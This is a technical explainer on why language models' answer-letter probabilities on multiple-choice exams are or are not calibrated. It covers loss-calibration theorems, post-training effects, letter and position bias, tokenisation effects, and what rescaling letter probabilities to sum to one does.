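Real networks are never exactly optimal, so it also matters how much miscalibration a small remaining gain allows. For cross-entropy with two outcomes, let $G$ be the largest reduction in loss that any smooth, bounded relabelling of the logits could achieve. Let $s$ be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that measures how strongly the model's errors correlate with smooth functions of its logit. Błasiok and colleagues show that

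$$2s^2 \le G \le 4s$$

In the example of 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, $s$ is 0.10 and $G$ is 0.0226, just above the lower limit of 0.020. Because that limit depends on the square of $s$, the remaining gain shrinks quickly as a model approaches calibration. The limit guarantees an error of at most one percentage point only when the remaining gain is at most 0.0002 nats per answer.

### The equivalence theorem for language models

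Nakkiran and colleagues extend this result to language models, which give probabilities to whole strings of text. They sort the strings into answer classes, such as all the replies that mean "Paris". A model's confidence $c$ is the total probability of its most likely class. The adjustments they consider raise or lower the probability of every string in that class by a common factor, which depends only on $c$, and then rescale everything to sum to one:

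$$p^{\tau}(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ is in the top class} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is a possible reply, and $\tau$ is any function that assigns each confidence a number between −1 and 1. Setting $\tau(0.7) = -0.442$, for example, turns a confidence of 70% into 60%. The theorem says that two statements are equivalent for any model, any way of sorting replies into classes, and any source of questions:

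$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p^{\tau}(y \mid x)\big] \ \text{ for every } \tau$$

$$\Pr(\text{top class correct} \mid c) = c \ \text{ for every confidence } c \text{ that occurs}$$

In words, a model's confidence in its top class is calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on that confidence would lower its loss. The reason becomes clear from the effect of a very small adjustment. Among questions with confidence $c$, the loss changes at a rate of

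$$\left.\frac{d}{d\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid c]\,\right|_{\tau=0} = c - \Pr(\text{top class correct} \mid c)$$

The right-hand side is the calibration gap, so in the running example the rate is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the rate is positive, lowering the confidence slightly lowers the loss, and if it is negative, raising the confidence slightly does. If the gap is zero, no adjustment of any size lowers the loss, because the loss is a convex function of $\tau$. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that nearly calibrated models are nearly optimal, and vice versa.

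The theorem covers only the top-ranked class. A similar equivalence holds for the full set of probabilities, but with many classes it involves too many adjustments to learn. This should be much less of a problem with only four letters, which fits the close match OpenAI found for all four of GPT-4's letter probabilities before post-training.

### Why letters are the easiest case

The adjustments are defined on whole replies, but a language model produces one token at a time. To make all replies that mean "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of first tokens such as "It" and "The" according to which answers each would probably lead to. It can do this only if it can estimate, before it produces the first token, how its probability is spread over the possible answers.

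On a lettered question, each option's class contains a single token, its letter, and one extra class contains all the tokens that name no option. The model's distribution over answers is then its next-token distribution, which the softmax computes at the first step. The adjustment simplifies to adding $\tau(c)$ to the logit of the top letter. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, adding −0.442 to the top logit gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. The model doesn't have to predict its own later text, and training applies the loss directly to the token whose calibration is in question.

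### Which steps are proved

The theorem connects calibration to a property of the loss, but it does not prove that training gives a model this property. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore present the whole explanation as a conjecture with three steps.

| Step | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| If a model can estimate its own distribution over answer classes, it can easily learn the adjustments | Partly proved | A small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from those estimates |
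| If it can easily learn the adjustments, pretraining leaves none that would lower the loss | Assumed | Proofs of weaker or related statements |
| If no adjustment would lower the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved | The equivalence theorem |

Letters automatically meet the condition in the top row, because the estimates are the letter probabilities themselves. The explanation then depends mostly on the middle row. It makes the fairly modest assumption that if brief further training could teach a model an adjustment that lowers its loss, then pretraining, which is vastly longer, should already have done so. A model can satisfy this assumption even if its predictions are well short of the best possible.

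The closest proof is in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). It concerns a network with the lowest loss possible for its number of nodes. A small second network, the auditor, uses the inputs and the predictions to pick out groups of cases in which the predictions are wrong on average. If such a group exists, attaching the auditor to the first network produces a slightly larger network with a lower loss. But the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than one and can't fall below zero, so it can drop sharply at only a limited number of network sizes. At all other sizes, no auditor can find a large error. For auditors with $k$ nodes, at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes allow an error above $\sqrt{\alpha}$. With 98 nodes and an error of 0.01, that is a million sizes.

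This proof is about the best network of a given size, whether or not anyone can find it. The paper states that the result does not cover how much data training needs or apply to specific training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers use in practice. Błasiok and colleagues suggest in their paper on proper losses that gradient descent would find any simple relabelling that lowers the loss, but they call this idea informal and speculative.

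*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a related result for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. If a recurrent network of suitable size minimises next-token loss, no test network below a certain size can reliably tell its next $k$ tokens from real text. The proof again shows that any successful test would reveal a way to lower the loss. However, the test must be smaller than the model, and checking calibration requires grouping questions by the model's own confidence. A smaller network may be unable to compute that confidence, so the theorem supports the assumption but does not prove it.

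Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) make a similar argument about whole responses in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the responses to which a base model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the total probability the model gives this set with the set's total probability in the training distribution. The difference, $\delta$, is also the rate at which the loss would change if one rescaled the probability of the whole set, so training should make it small. A small $\delta$ is a weaker condition than a low ECE because $\delta$ is measured at one threshold instead of at every level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues also note that a uniform distribution has $\delta = 0$, even though it contains no information about the language.

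### The exam must resemble the training text

The equivalence theorem links loss and calibration on the same set of questions, so a model is calibrated on an exam only if its loss is locally optimal on that exam. A model could have an almost optimal average loss over the training text and still be badly calibrated on exams. Suppose that one token in a million in that text is the letter of an exam answer. Correcting the gap between 70% confidence and 60% accuracy would lower the loss by 0.0226 nats on each of those letters, but by only about 0.00000002 nats per token on average.

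Calibration errors on different kinds of question can also cancel out, as in the earlier case of law and geography. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers in both subjects, but is right 60% of the time in law and 80% in geography, with equally many questions in each. It is calibrated on the two subjects together. If each question has two options, its loss is 0.611 nats, and no adjustment based on confidence alone can reduce that. An adjustment that also depends on the subject could change the confidence to 60% in law and 80% in geography, which would reduce the loss to 0.587. Nakkiran and colleagues show that calibration on each of several kinds of question is equivalent to local optimality against adjustments that can also depend on the kind. In practice, the model has to recognise what kind of text it is reading to make such adjustments.

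This may be why the prompt matters. Training text is large and varied, and it plausibly includes quizzes with answer keys, so a well-formatted exam question may resemble text the model was trained on. Solved examples increase the resemblance, which may be one reason Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration with them. An unusual layout could make calibration worse because it differs from the text on which the model's loss is low.

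For the model to be calibrated, familiar text must also give the right answers. The loss compares the model's probabilities with the letter in the training text, whether or not that letter is correct. If 10% of the answer keys in the training text were wrong in ways the model could not predict, the model would minimize its loss by giving about 90% even to answers that were certainly right. It would then be underconfident on an exam with an accurate key. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a different problem with TruthfulQA: its questions about common misconceptions are unlike typical training text, so the theory does not predict calibration on them. Yet Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the options had letters, a result the theory allows but does not explain.

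The theory also does not explain why calibration over letters improved with model size, because size does not appear in it explicitly. Larger models may be better at recognising exam questions or at learning the adjustments, but neither explanation follows from the theorem.

The loss that matters is also the loss on new questions, because a network can lower its loss on familiar examples by memorising them, without learning how often it will be right elsewhere. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why some earlier image classifiers were overconfident. Developers trained them repeatedly on small datasets until the classifiers fitted almost every example, after which higher confidence still reduced the training loss. Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so their loss on each new passage is close to their loss on unseen text. Nakkiran and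 colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the number of errors falls.

### Why post-training removes the guarantee

The argument needs a proper loss, and several forms of post-training use a different objective. Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. Suppose a model answers by choosing letters at random according to its probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On two-option questions where its preferred letter is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is

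$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This rises steadily with $q$, so the best policy is to give the preferred letter a probability of 1.

| Probability of preferred letter | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.540 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.580 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |

If the model starts at 70%, moving down to 60% improves its cross-entropy, while moving up towards 100% increases its reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the change but does not make the true frequency the target.

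Training on human preferences can have a similar effect even when nobody rewards correct answers. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched human preferences would give the preferred reply 70% of their combined probability. Preference training tends to push this share higher. Xiao and colleagues argue that the effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

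Developers usually still use cross-entropy, a proper loss, when they post-train models on example instructions and replies. The argument therefore still applies, but only to questions that resemble those examples. Xiao and colleagues also used cross-entropy to further train models that preference training had made overconfident. They trained on exam questions with the correct letters, in some cases adding a term that directly penalised miscalibration. The ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. The theory would predict this drop, but the new training also taught the models the subjects of the questions, so this is not a clean test.

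The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training, but it doesn't imply that such training must ruin calibration. Post-trained models differ widely in calibration, which is compatible with this. A developer could also restore the incentive to give true frequencies by adding a proper scoring rule to the reward.

### Calibration at any level of knowledge

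By the argument so far, a model can be calibrated even if it has learned little about the questions. Xiao and colleagues make this explicit by treating the writer of a multiple-choice test as a random process. For each question $x$, the process draws the position of the correct answer from a probability distribution over the four positions. They show that a model that assigns exactly these probabilities to the positions has an ECE of zero. This is almost true by definition, since the correct positions are drawn from the same probabilities.

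Their two extreme examples are a purely random process, which gives every position 25% on every question, and a deterministic process, which gives one position 100% on each question. The model that matches the random process is the 25% guesser described earlier. Both processes keep the four letters about equally common in the answer key. One can add a case between them, in which the model can rule out two options on each question but cannot choose between the other two.

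| What the model can tell | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that each letter is equally common | 25% | 0 | 1.386 |
| That two of the options are wrong | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Which option is correct | 100% | 0 | 0 |

These models have the same ECE but different cross-entropy. Training therefore favours knowledge as well as calibration, but a model can become calibrated with very little knowledge. If it has learned only that one of four equally common letters follows "Answer:", it is already in the top row, where no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss. Xiao and colleagues therefore define their ideal model as the most accurate of those with zero ECE.

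To move down the table, a model needs information about individual questions, but this doesn't have to be knowledge of the subject. If the longest of four options were correct 40% of the time on an exam, a model that had learned only this pattern could give the longest option 40% and the others 20% each. It would be perfectly calibrated on that exam without using the question.

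## Whether a letter's probability measures belief in the option

In the planet example, the model gave B a renormalised probability of 0.75. This is the probability that the next token is the letter B. It equals the model's probability that Mercury has the shortest year only if the model connects each letter to the right option and doesn't favour any letter for other reasons.

### How a model connects letters to options

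*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) divides the task into predicting the answer phrase and then mapping it to its letter. Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the mapping symbol binding. They tested it by asking the same question with its options in different orders. A model that binds well changes its letter whenever its chosen answer moves. Solved examples in the prompt made the models more consistent. Robinson and Wingate also suggest that training on code helps, since programs often look items up by label or position in a list.

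Some evidence suggests that models carry out the two parts at different points in the computation. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Just after the last option, a probe could predict which position in the list held the winning content. When the researchers reassigned the letters but left the contents in place, the probe could still predict the position but not the letter. Probes could predict the letter only in later layers, close to where the answer should appear.

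The study covers only two fairly small models, but earlier work on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla also points to a separate mapping step. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes attention heads that promote the correct letter. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. These heads partly represent an option as the nth item in a list, although this explained their behaviour less well when the labels were random. If the letter comes from a later step, a preference for a letter or position can change the letter's probability at that step without changing how the model rates the option's content.

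### Moving the right answer

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured such preferences in 20 models. In one test, they moved the correct answer to the same letter on every MMLU question, with no solved examples in the prompt. A model that responded only to content would score the same whichever letter they chose. Some of the accuracies are shown below. All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo are base models.

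| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA 30B's accuracy rose 15 points when every correct answer was A and fell 12 when every correct answer was D. On 1,000 questions with equally many correct answers at each letter, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. The favoured letter differed between models, even between models of different sizes trained on the same data.

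Zheng and colleagues tested whether the bias came from the letters or the positions by shuffling the labels in one test and removing them in another. Shuffling them, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, separates each letter from its usual place, while removing them leaves only the positions. They measured the bias by RStd, the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups of questions whose correct answer is at A, at B and so on. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with none. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the letters, and that position effects are real but irregular. However, removing the labels slightly increased the bias on MMLU in Llama 2 13B and 70B. The comparison is also imperfect because removing the labels changes the task, since the model then has to answer with the whole option.

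The earlier argument about loss implies that next-token training should remove a fixed letter bias on familiar text, because adding a constant to one letter's logit is a very simple adjustment. The results with five solved examples roughly fit this, with RStd falling from 8.3 to 1.8 points for LLaMA 65B and from 4.1 to 1.9 for Llama 2 70B. But examples can also introduce a new bias, as with LLaMA 30B, which went from under-selecting C to over-selecting it.

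### What a letter bias does to calibration

Suppose a question has two options, and the model's probabilities for their contents are calibrated. The model gives 60% to the content it favours, and a bias then adds 20 percentage points to whichever option is listed as A.

| Favoured content | Probability of A | Probability of B | Answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 80% | 20% | A | 80% | 60% |
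| At B | 60% | 40% | A | 60% | 40% |

The model is overconfident by 20 points in both orders, even though its probabilities for the options' contents were right. If the two orders are equally common, its accuracy also falls from 60% to 50%. A bias this large on most questions would be obvious in a reliability diagram, so good calibration over letters is evidence that the letter probabilities follow the contents fairly closely on average.

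The evidence is weaker for individual questions, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the model gives 80% to the content it favours on another set of questions, and that content is at B. The bias reduces B's probability to 60%, so the model still picks B and is right 80% of the time, but reports only 60% confidence. If a test has equal numbers of these questions and those in the second row of the table, answers in the 60% confidence bin are right exactly 60% of the time, and the reliability diagram shows no error. Plotting A and B answers separately would reveal the error, since at the same confidence A is right 40% of the time and B 80%.

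RStd and the answer-moving test are computed from the model's choices, whereas calibration depends on its probabilities. A guesser might give A 25.3% and each of the other three letters 24.9%. It would always choose A, so its accuracy would be 100% when every correct answer is at A and 0% when none are. On a balanced exam, its ECE would be only 0.003. A tiny bias can decide the answer whenever the model has almost no preference between the contents of the options, so large swings in accuracy don't necessarily mean the probabilities are far off.

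### Separating the letter from the content

Zheng and colleagues' method for removing the bias, PriDe, works on the probabilities directly. It treats each observed letter probability as the product of a prior for the letter and a probability for the content next to it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(l \mid q, I) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{prior}}(l \mid q)\, P_{\text{content}}(o_{I,l} \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $I$ is an order of the options, $o_{I,l}$ is the content at letter $l$ in that order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The method assumes that neither factor depends on the order.

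To estimate the prior, the researchers rotate the $n$ options through $n$ orders so that each content appears once at each letter. Averaged over these orders, the logarithms of the content probabilities are the same for every letter, which leaves only the prior to make a difference:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(l \mid q) = \operatorname{softmax}_l\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \ln P_{\text{observed}}(l \mid q, I)\right)$$

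They do this for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and average the resulting priors. For every other question, they run the model once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior, and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

In the two-option example, the observed probabilities of A and B are 80% and 20% in one order, and 60% and 40% in the other. The formula gives a prior of 71% for A and 29% for B. Dividing the observed probabilities by this prior gives the favoured content 62% in both orders, close to the original 60%. The small error arises because the example adds the bias to the probability, whereas PriDe assumes that the bias multiplies it. Averaging the favoured content's observed probabilities, 80% and 40%, gives exactly 60%, but requires running the model on every question in every order.

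The following results are for MMLU without solved examples, with RStd in points first and accuracy second.

| Model | Original | PriDe, 5% sample | Average of four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0, 35.8% | 5.5, 40.2% | 6.1, 46.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 8.5, 53.1% | 3.6, 54.0% | 3.2, 57.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 8.3, 56.9% | 1.9, 58.5% | 3.1, 61.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1, 64.0% | 5.7, 64.3% | 2.5, 66.6% |
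| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5, 67.2% | 2.8, 68.0% | 1.1, 69.8% |

Over all 20 models, PriDe lowered RStd by an average of 5.6 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging over four orders lowered RStd by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but took nearly four times as much computation. For Llama 2 70B, which already had little bias, PriDe made the bias on MMLU slightly worse. Most of the answers PriDe changed had low confidence, and the new answer had usually been among the model's top two, as one would expect if letter bias mostly changes the answer when the model only slightly prefers one option over another.

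### Order effects in newer models

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) studied 41 models on 12 benchmarks and separated two things that a single bias score combines. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model chooses different content when the options are rotated. The positional skew is how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters. More accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities.

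Dividing by a letter prior, as PriDe does, reduced the skew but removed almost none of the flips. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of them, partly by giving the same wrong option in every order. If the letter prior were the same for every question and the order had no other effect, PriDe would have removed the flips too. So either the letter preference varies between questions, or the order affects how the model rates the options' contents, or both. Even a corrected letter probability is only an approximate measure of belief in the option.

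Option order still matters in some large recent models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with models that answered directly. The gap between the best and worst letter was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.8 for Qwen3-32B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues conclude that scale reduces the bias, though the trend is uneven. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the gap fell to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The study recorded only the chosen letters, so small differences in probability could again explain some of these gaps.

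Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured calibration in small models whose weights they had rounded to save memory. One question was about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the correct option was "flashlights and extra batteries". Qwen3-0.6B with 4-bit weights answered A in all four orders of the options, whichever option was there. Averaging each option's probability over the four orders still put the correct one first, at 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up. Across four benchmarks, averaging over orders reduced this model's expected calibration error from 0.33 to 0.09. It also raised accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%. If the model was overconfident throughout, the rise in accuracy accounts for about half of the fall in calibration error. The rest would come from lower confidence, since averaging flattens the probabilities when the model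 favors different options in different orders.

### The space before the letter

Letter probabilities also depend on which token counts as the letter. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "D" and "D" with a space before it. After "Answer:", a researcher can put the space in the prompt and read the probability of "D", or leave it out and read the probability of the token that includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 models, using renormalised probabilities and ten bins for the ECE. Some of its MMLU results without solved examples follow, with accuracy first and ECE second.

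| Model | Letter alone | Space and letter together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.25%, 2.16% | 38.88%, 1.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47%, 2.58% | 63.93%, 0.50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25%, 7.40% | 57.95%, 1.74% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17%, 1.40% | 60.28%, 0.51% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 Instruct | 59.70%, 12.83% | 60.05%, 11.98% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43%, 20.34% | 57.77%, 20.36% |

Keeping the space with the letter improved accuracy in every model on MMLU and lowered the ECE in most. The largest gain in accuracy, over 11%, was for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. The choice also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. With five solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B still gained about two points, but when it reasoned before answering, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant.

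A likely reason is that tokenisers normally join the space to the letter in the complete text "Answer: D", so the model has seen the joined form far more often in training. The theory predicts better calibration on familiar text. In any case, the question and options were identical under both methods, so the difference in ECE comes from how the researchers read the answer. For base models such as Gemma 3 4B, the method can determine whether the letter probabilities look well calibrated.

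Llama 2 7B has a low ECE here, yet it had one of the strongest letter biases in Zheng and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a model with low accuracy can have both, because a slight preference for a letter can determine its answers to many questions without making its confidence much too high.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

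Post-trained models raise a further problem because a chat model may start its reply with "Sure", for example, or refuse to answer, instead of giving a letter. Researchers can still compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position, even if most of the probability is on other tokens. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the most probable of these letters matched the option the model chose in its written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models and used a trained classifier to identify the written choice.

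On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for only a single letter, the option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the model's written answer on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, 13.2% for the 70B version and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. The 7B model's written answers were right 41.0% of the time, compared with 34.9% for its first-token choices. Refusals explain some of the disagreement, since the 7B model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section. The first-token choice was also easy to sway. On a set of opinion questions, a sample answer of "C" in the instructions led Llama 2 70B Chat to give C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

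A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. For Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct, whose written answers and first-token choices disagreed on more than half the questions, the written answers had less letter bias, even after the first-token choices were corrected with PriDe. For Mistral 7B Instruct, whose answers usually began with a letter, the two were about equally stable. Part of the mismatch arose because the letter was not always the first token. Gemma often began by repeating "Answer:", which made its letter the third token, and reading the probabilities there made the results slightly more stable.

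Another remedy is to write the opening words of the reply for the model, so that a letter is the natural next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that this made the most likely first token a valid letter much more often and raised accuracy, with gains of over 60 points for some models. Plaut and colleagues also avoid the problem by reading the probability wherever the letter appears in the reply.

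## What rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to one does

A renormalised letter probability leaves out the probability the model gave to tokens other than the letters. In the planet example the letter mass was 0.80, so rescaling raised B only from 0.60 to 0.75. But the letter mass can be much lower. If the model gives B 0.06, A 0.02, and C and D 0.01 each, the letter mass is 0.10, and dividing by it gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The ratios between the letters stay the same, but the model now counts as 60% confident in B when it had only a 6% chance of writing B next.

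The 0.60 is the conditional probability that the next token is B, given that it is one of the four letters. It describes the one case in ten in which the model starts its reply with one of those letters. Whether it also describes the model's confidence depends on what the model would have said in the other nine.

### What the missing probability could mean

The same four letter values are compatible with very different models.

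| Where most of the 0.90 lies | Likely reply | What rescaling gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Mercury" | The right option, in words | 0.60 is too low for B |
| "Venus" | A different option, in words | The model prefers A, not B |
| "The" or a line break | An opening phrase, then an answer | Possibly nothing |
| "I", as in "I don't know" | No answer | 0.60 hides most of the doubt |

Some notation makes the condition for a harmless rescaling exact. Let $m$ be the letter mass and $u$ the share of all replies that never settle on an option. Among the replies that start with some other token and settle on an option later, let $r(l)$ be the share that choose option $l$. The total probability that the model ends up choosing $l$ is

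$$Q(l) = m\,\tilde{P}(l) + (1 - m - u)\,r(l)$$

With a letter mass of 0.10, the first term contributes only 0.06 to B's total. If every other reply chooses an option and 60% of them choose B, the total is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.60, and rescaling gives the right number. If only 30% of them choose B, the total is 0.33. If half of all replies decline to answer and 60% of the remaining 0.40 choose B, the total is 0.06 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.30. From the raw values alone, we can tell only that the total is between 0.06 and 0.96.

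Rescaling is therefore accurate if nearly all replies choose an option and the replies that don't start with a letter choose in the same proportions as those that do. These conditions can fail badly. Llama 2 7B Chat's most probable letter differed from its written answer on about half of the MMLU questions, partly because it refused to answer some.

### How much the measured calibration error changes

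Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the effect of rescaling on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used five datasets: film-review sentiment, logical inference, news topics, and two exam collections, ARC-Challenge and the ten-option MMLU-Pro. Five versions of the prompt per dataset gave 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, each tested on 500 questions. They calculated the ECE of each combination from the raw probabilities and again from the rescaled ones.

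The two values differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The median difference was 0.065, so a minority of large differences raised the average. The differences also depended on the prompt.

| Version of the prompt | Mean change in ECE | Median change | Share above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.135 | 0.028 | 24% |
| Instruction moved before the question | 0.085 | 0.056 | 4% |
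| Three solved examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 52% |
| Different output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 24% |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 16% |

These are absolute changes, so they do not show whether rescaling made calibration look better or worse. Either is possible because rescaling only raises confidence. If a model is underconfident at every level both before and after rescaling, its ECE falls by the average rise in confidence, and if it is overconfident at every level, its ECE rises by that amount. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives its top letter a raw probability of 0.60 has an ECE of zero. With a letter mass of 0.80, rescaling raises the 0.60 to 0.75 and the ECE to 0.15.

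Rescaling made the largest difference for Mistral-7B-Instruct on film reviews, when the prompt used a changed instruction about the output format. It cut the ECE from 0.891 to 0.066. Since rescaling can't lower confidence, the raw probabilities must have been far too low. These figures mean that the model was right on about nine reviews in ten, or more, while its chosen label had an average raw probability of about 0.1 at most. The model would look either badly miscalibrated or fairly well calibrated, depending on which ECE was reported.

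The large changes with solved examples are harder to explain, because examples should make a letter more likely as the next token and so reduce the effect of rescaling. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that probability often spread over letters from the examples or over words that begin an explanation. When the letters in the examples are also valid answers, only the spread over words can help explain the changes, because rescaling doesn't remove probability from valid letters.

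All five models are small and instruction-tuned, so the study shows how sensitive ECE can be to this choice, but not how much rescaling contributes to the good calibration of large base models. The choice hardly matters for some models. For example, Qwen3.8-27B had a median letter mass of 0.997 in the tests of Jev described earlier.

### Letter mass depends heavily on the prompt

If the missing probability mostly expressed doubt about the answer, letter mass should depend mainly on how hard the questions are for the model. Müller and colleagues initially thought raw probabilities might let a model express general uncertainty by putting less probability on every letter when it did not know the answer. They changed their minds after giving the same 25,316 questions to each model with four different prompts and calculating the average letter mass.

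| How the prompt ends | Base models | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct Answer:", after long instructions | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| "The correct answer is", with no instructions | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| "The label of the correct answer choice is", after long instructions | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| An opening answer tag, after instructions | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

The questions were equally hard in every row, yet the base models' letter mass varied between 0.16 and 0.59. The best prompt for base models was also one of the worst for instruction-tuned models. With three of the prompts, one base model, Mistral-Nemo, always had a letter among its 20 most likely tokens, but with the fourth it had none on 12,574 questions, about half of the total. Changing the last line of the prompt doesn't change what a model knows about science, so most of this variation must come from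 the format.

Müller and colleagues also compared reliability diagrams with and without rescaling for the base version of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and report that rescaling significantly improved its calibration. They conclude that raw probabilities reflect both confidence and what they call task comprehension. This explanation is partly circular, because they measure task comprehension by the total probability on the option letters. The comparison between prompts is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

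Müller and colleagues used the first prompt for all their final results because it had the highest average letter mass over the three kinds of model. For base models alone, the average was only 0.24, and rescaling at that letter mass multiplies each letter probability by about four. The treatment of other tokens can therefore matter most for base models, which are the models the original claim about calibration concerns.

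Karmakar and Chatterjee's results on ARC-Challenge also show that a model can know the answer even when it is unlikely to start its reply with a letter. On four of their prompts, the five models got 79.6% of the questions right on average. When the fifth prompt told them to reason first, the score fell to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program checked for a letter at the start of the reply, and most replies started with a word such as "The" or "Let". Karmakar and Chatterjee then added "Final answer:" to the end of the same replies and let each model produce only a letter, and the score rose to 80.8%. These letters came after the reasoning, however, so the experiment can't show that the small letter probabilities at the start were in the right proportions.

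Some models put almost no probability on the option letters. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked 26 small models with public weights whether various statements were true. The options were yes, no, unsure, and prefer not to answer. For 17 of the models, the total probability on the option letters was zero to the precision reported. Choosing the most probable letter still produced an answer every time, but 15 of the 17 models gave the same letter for almost every statement. Rescaling their letter probabilities would produce what looks like a proper distribution over the options but contains almost no information about the statement.

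But one of the other two, Zephyr-7B-alpha, kept choosing the same content when Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, so its letter probabilities were informative even though they added up to almost zero. A low total is therefore a reason to check whether the model's letter choices follow the content of the options, but it isn't enough by itself to dismiss the letter probabilities.

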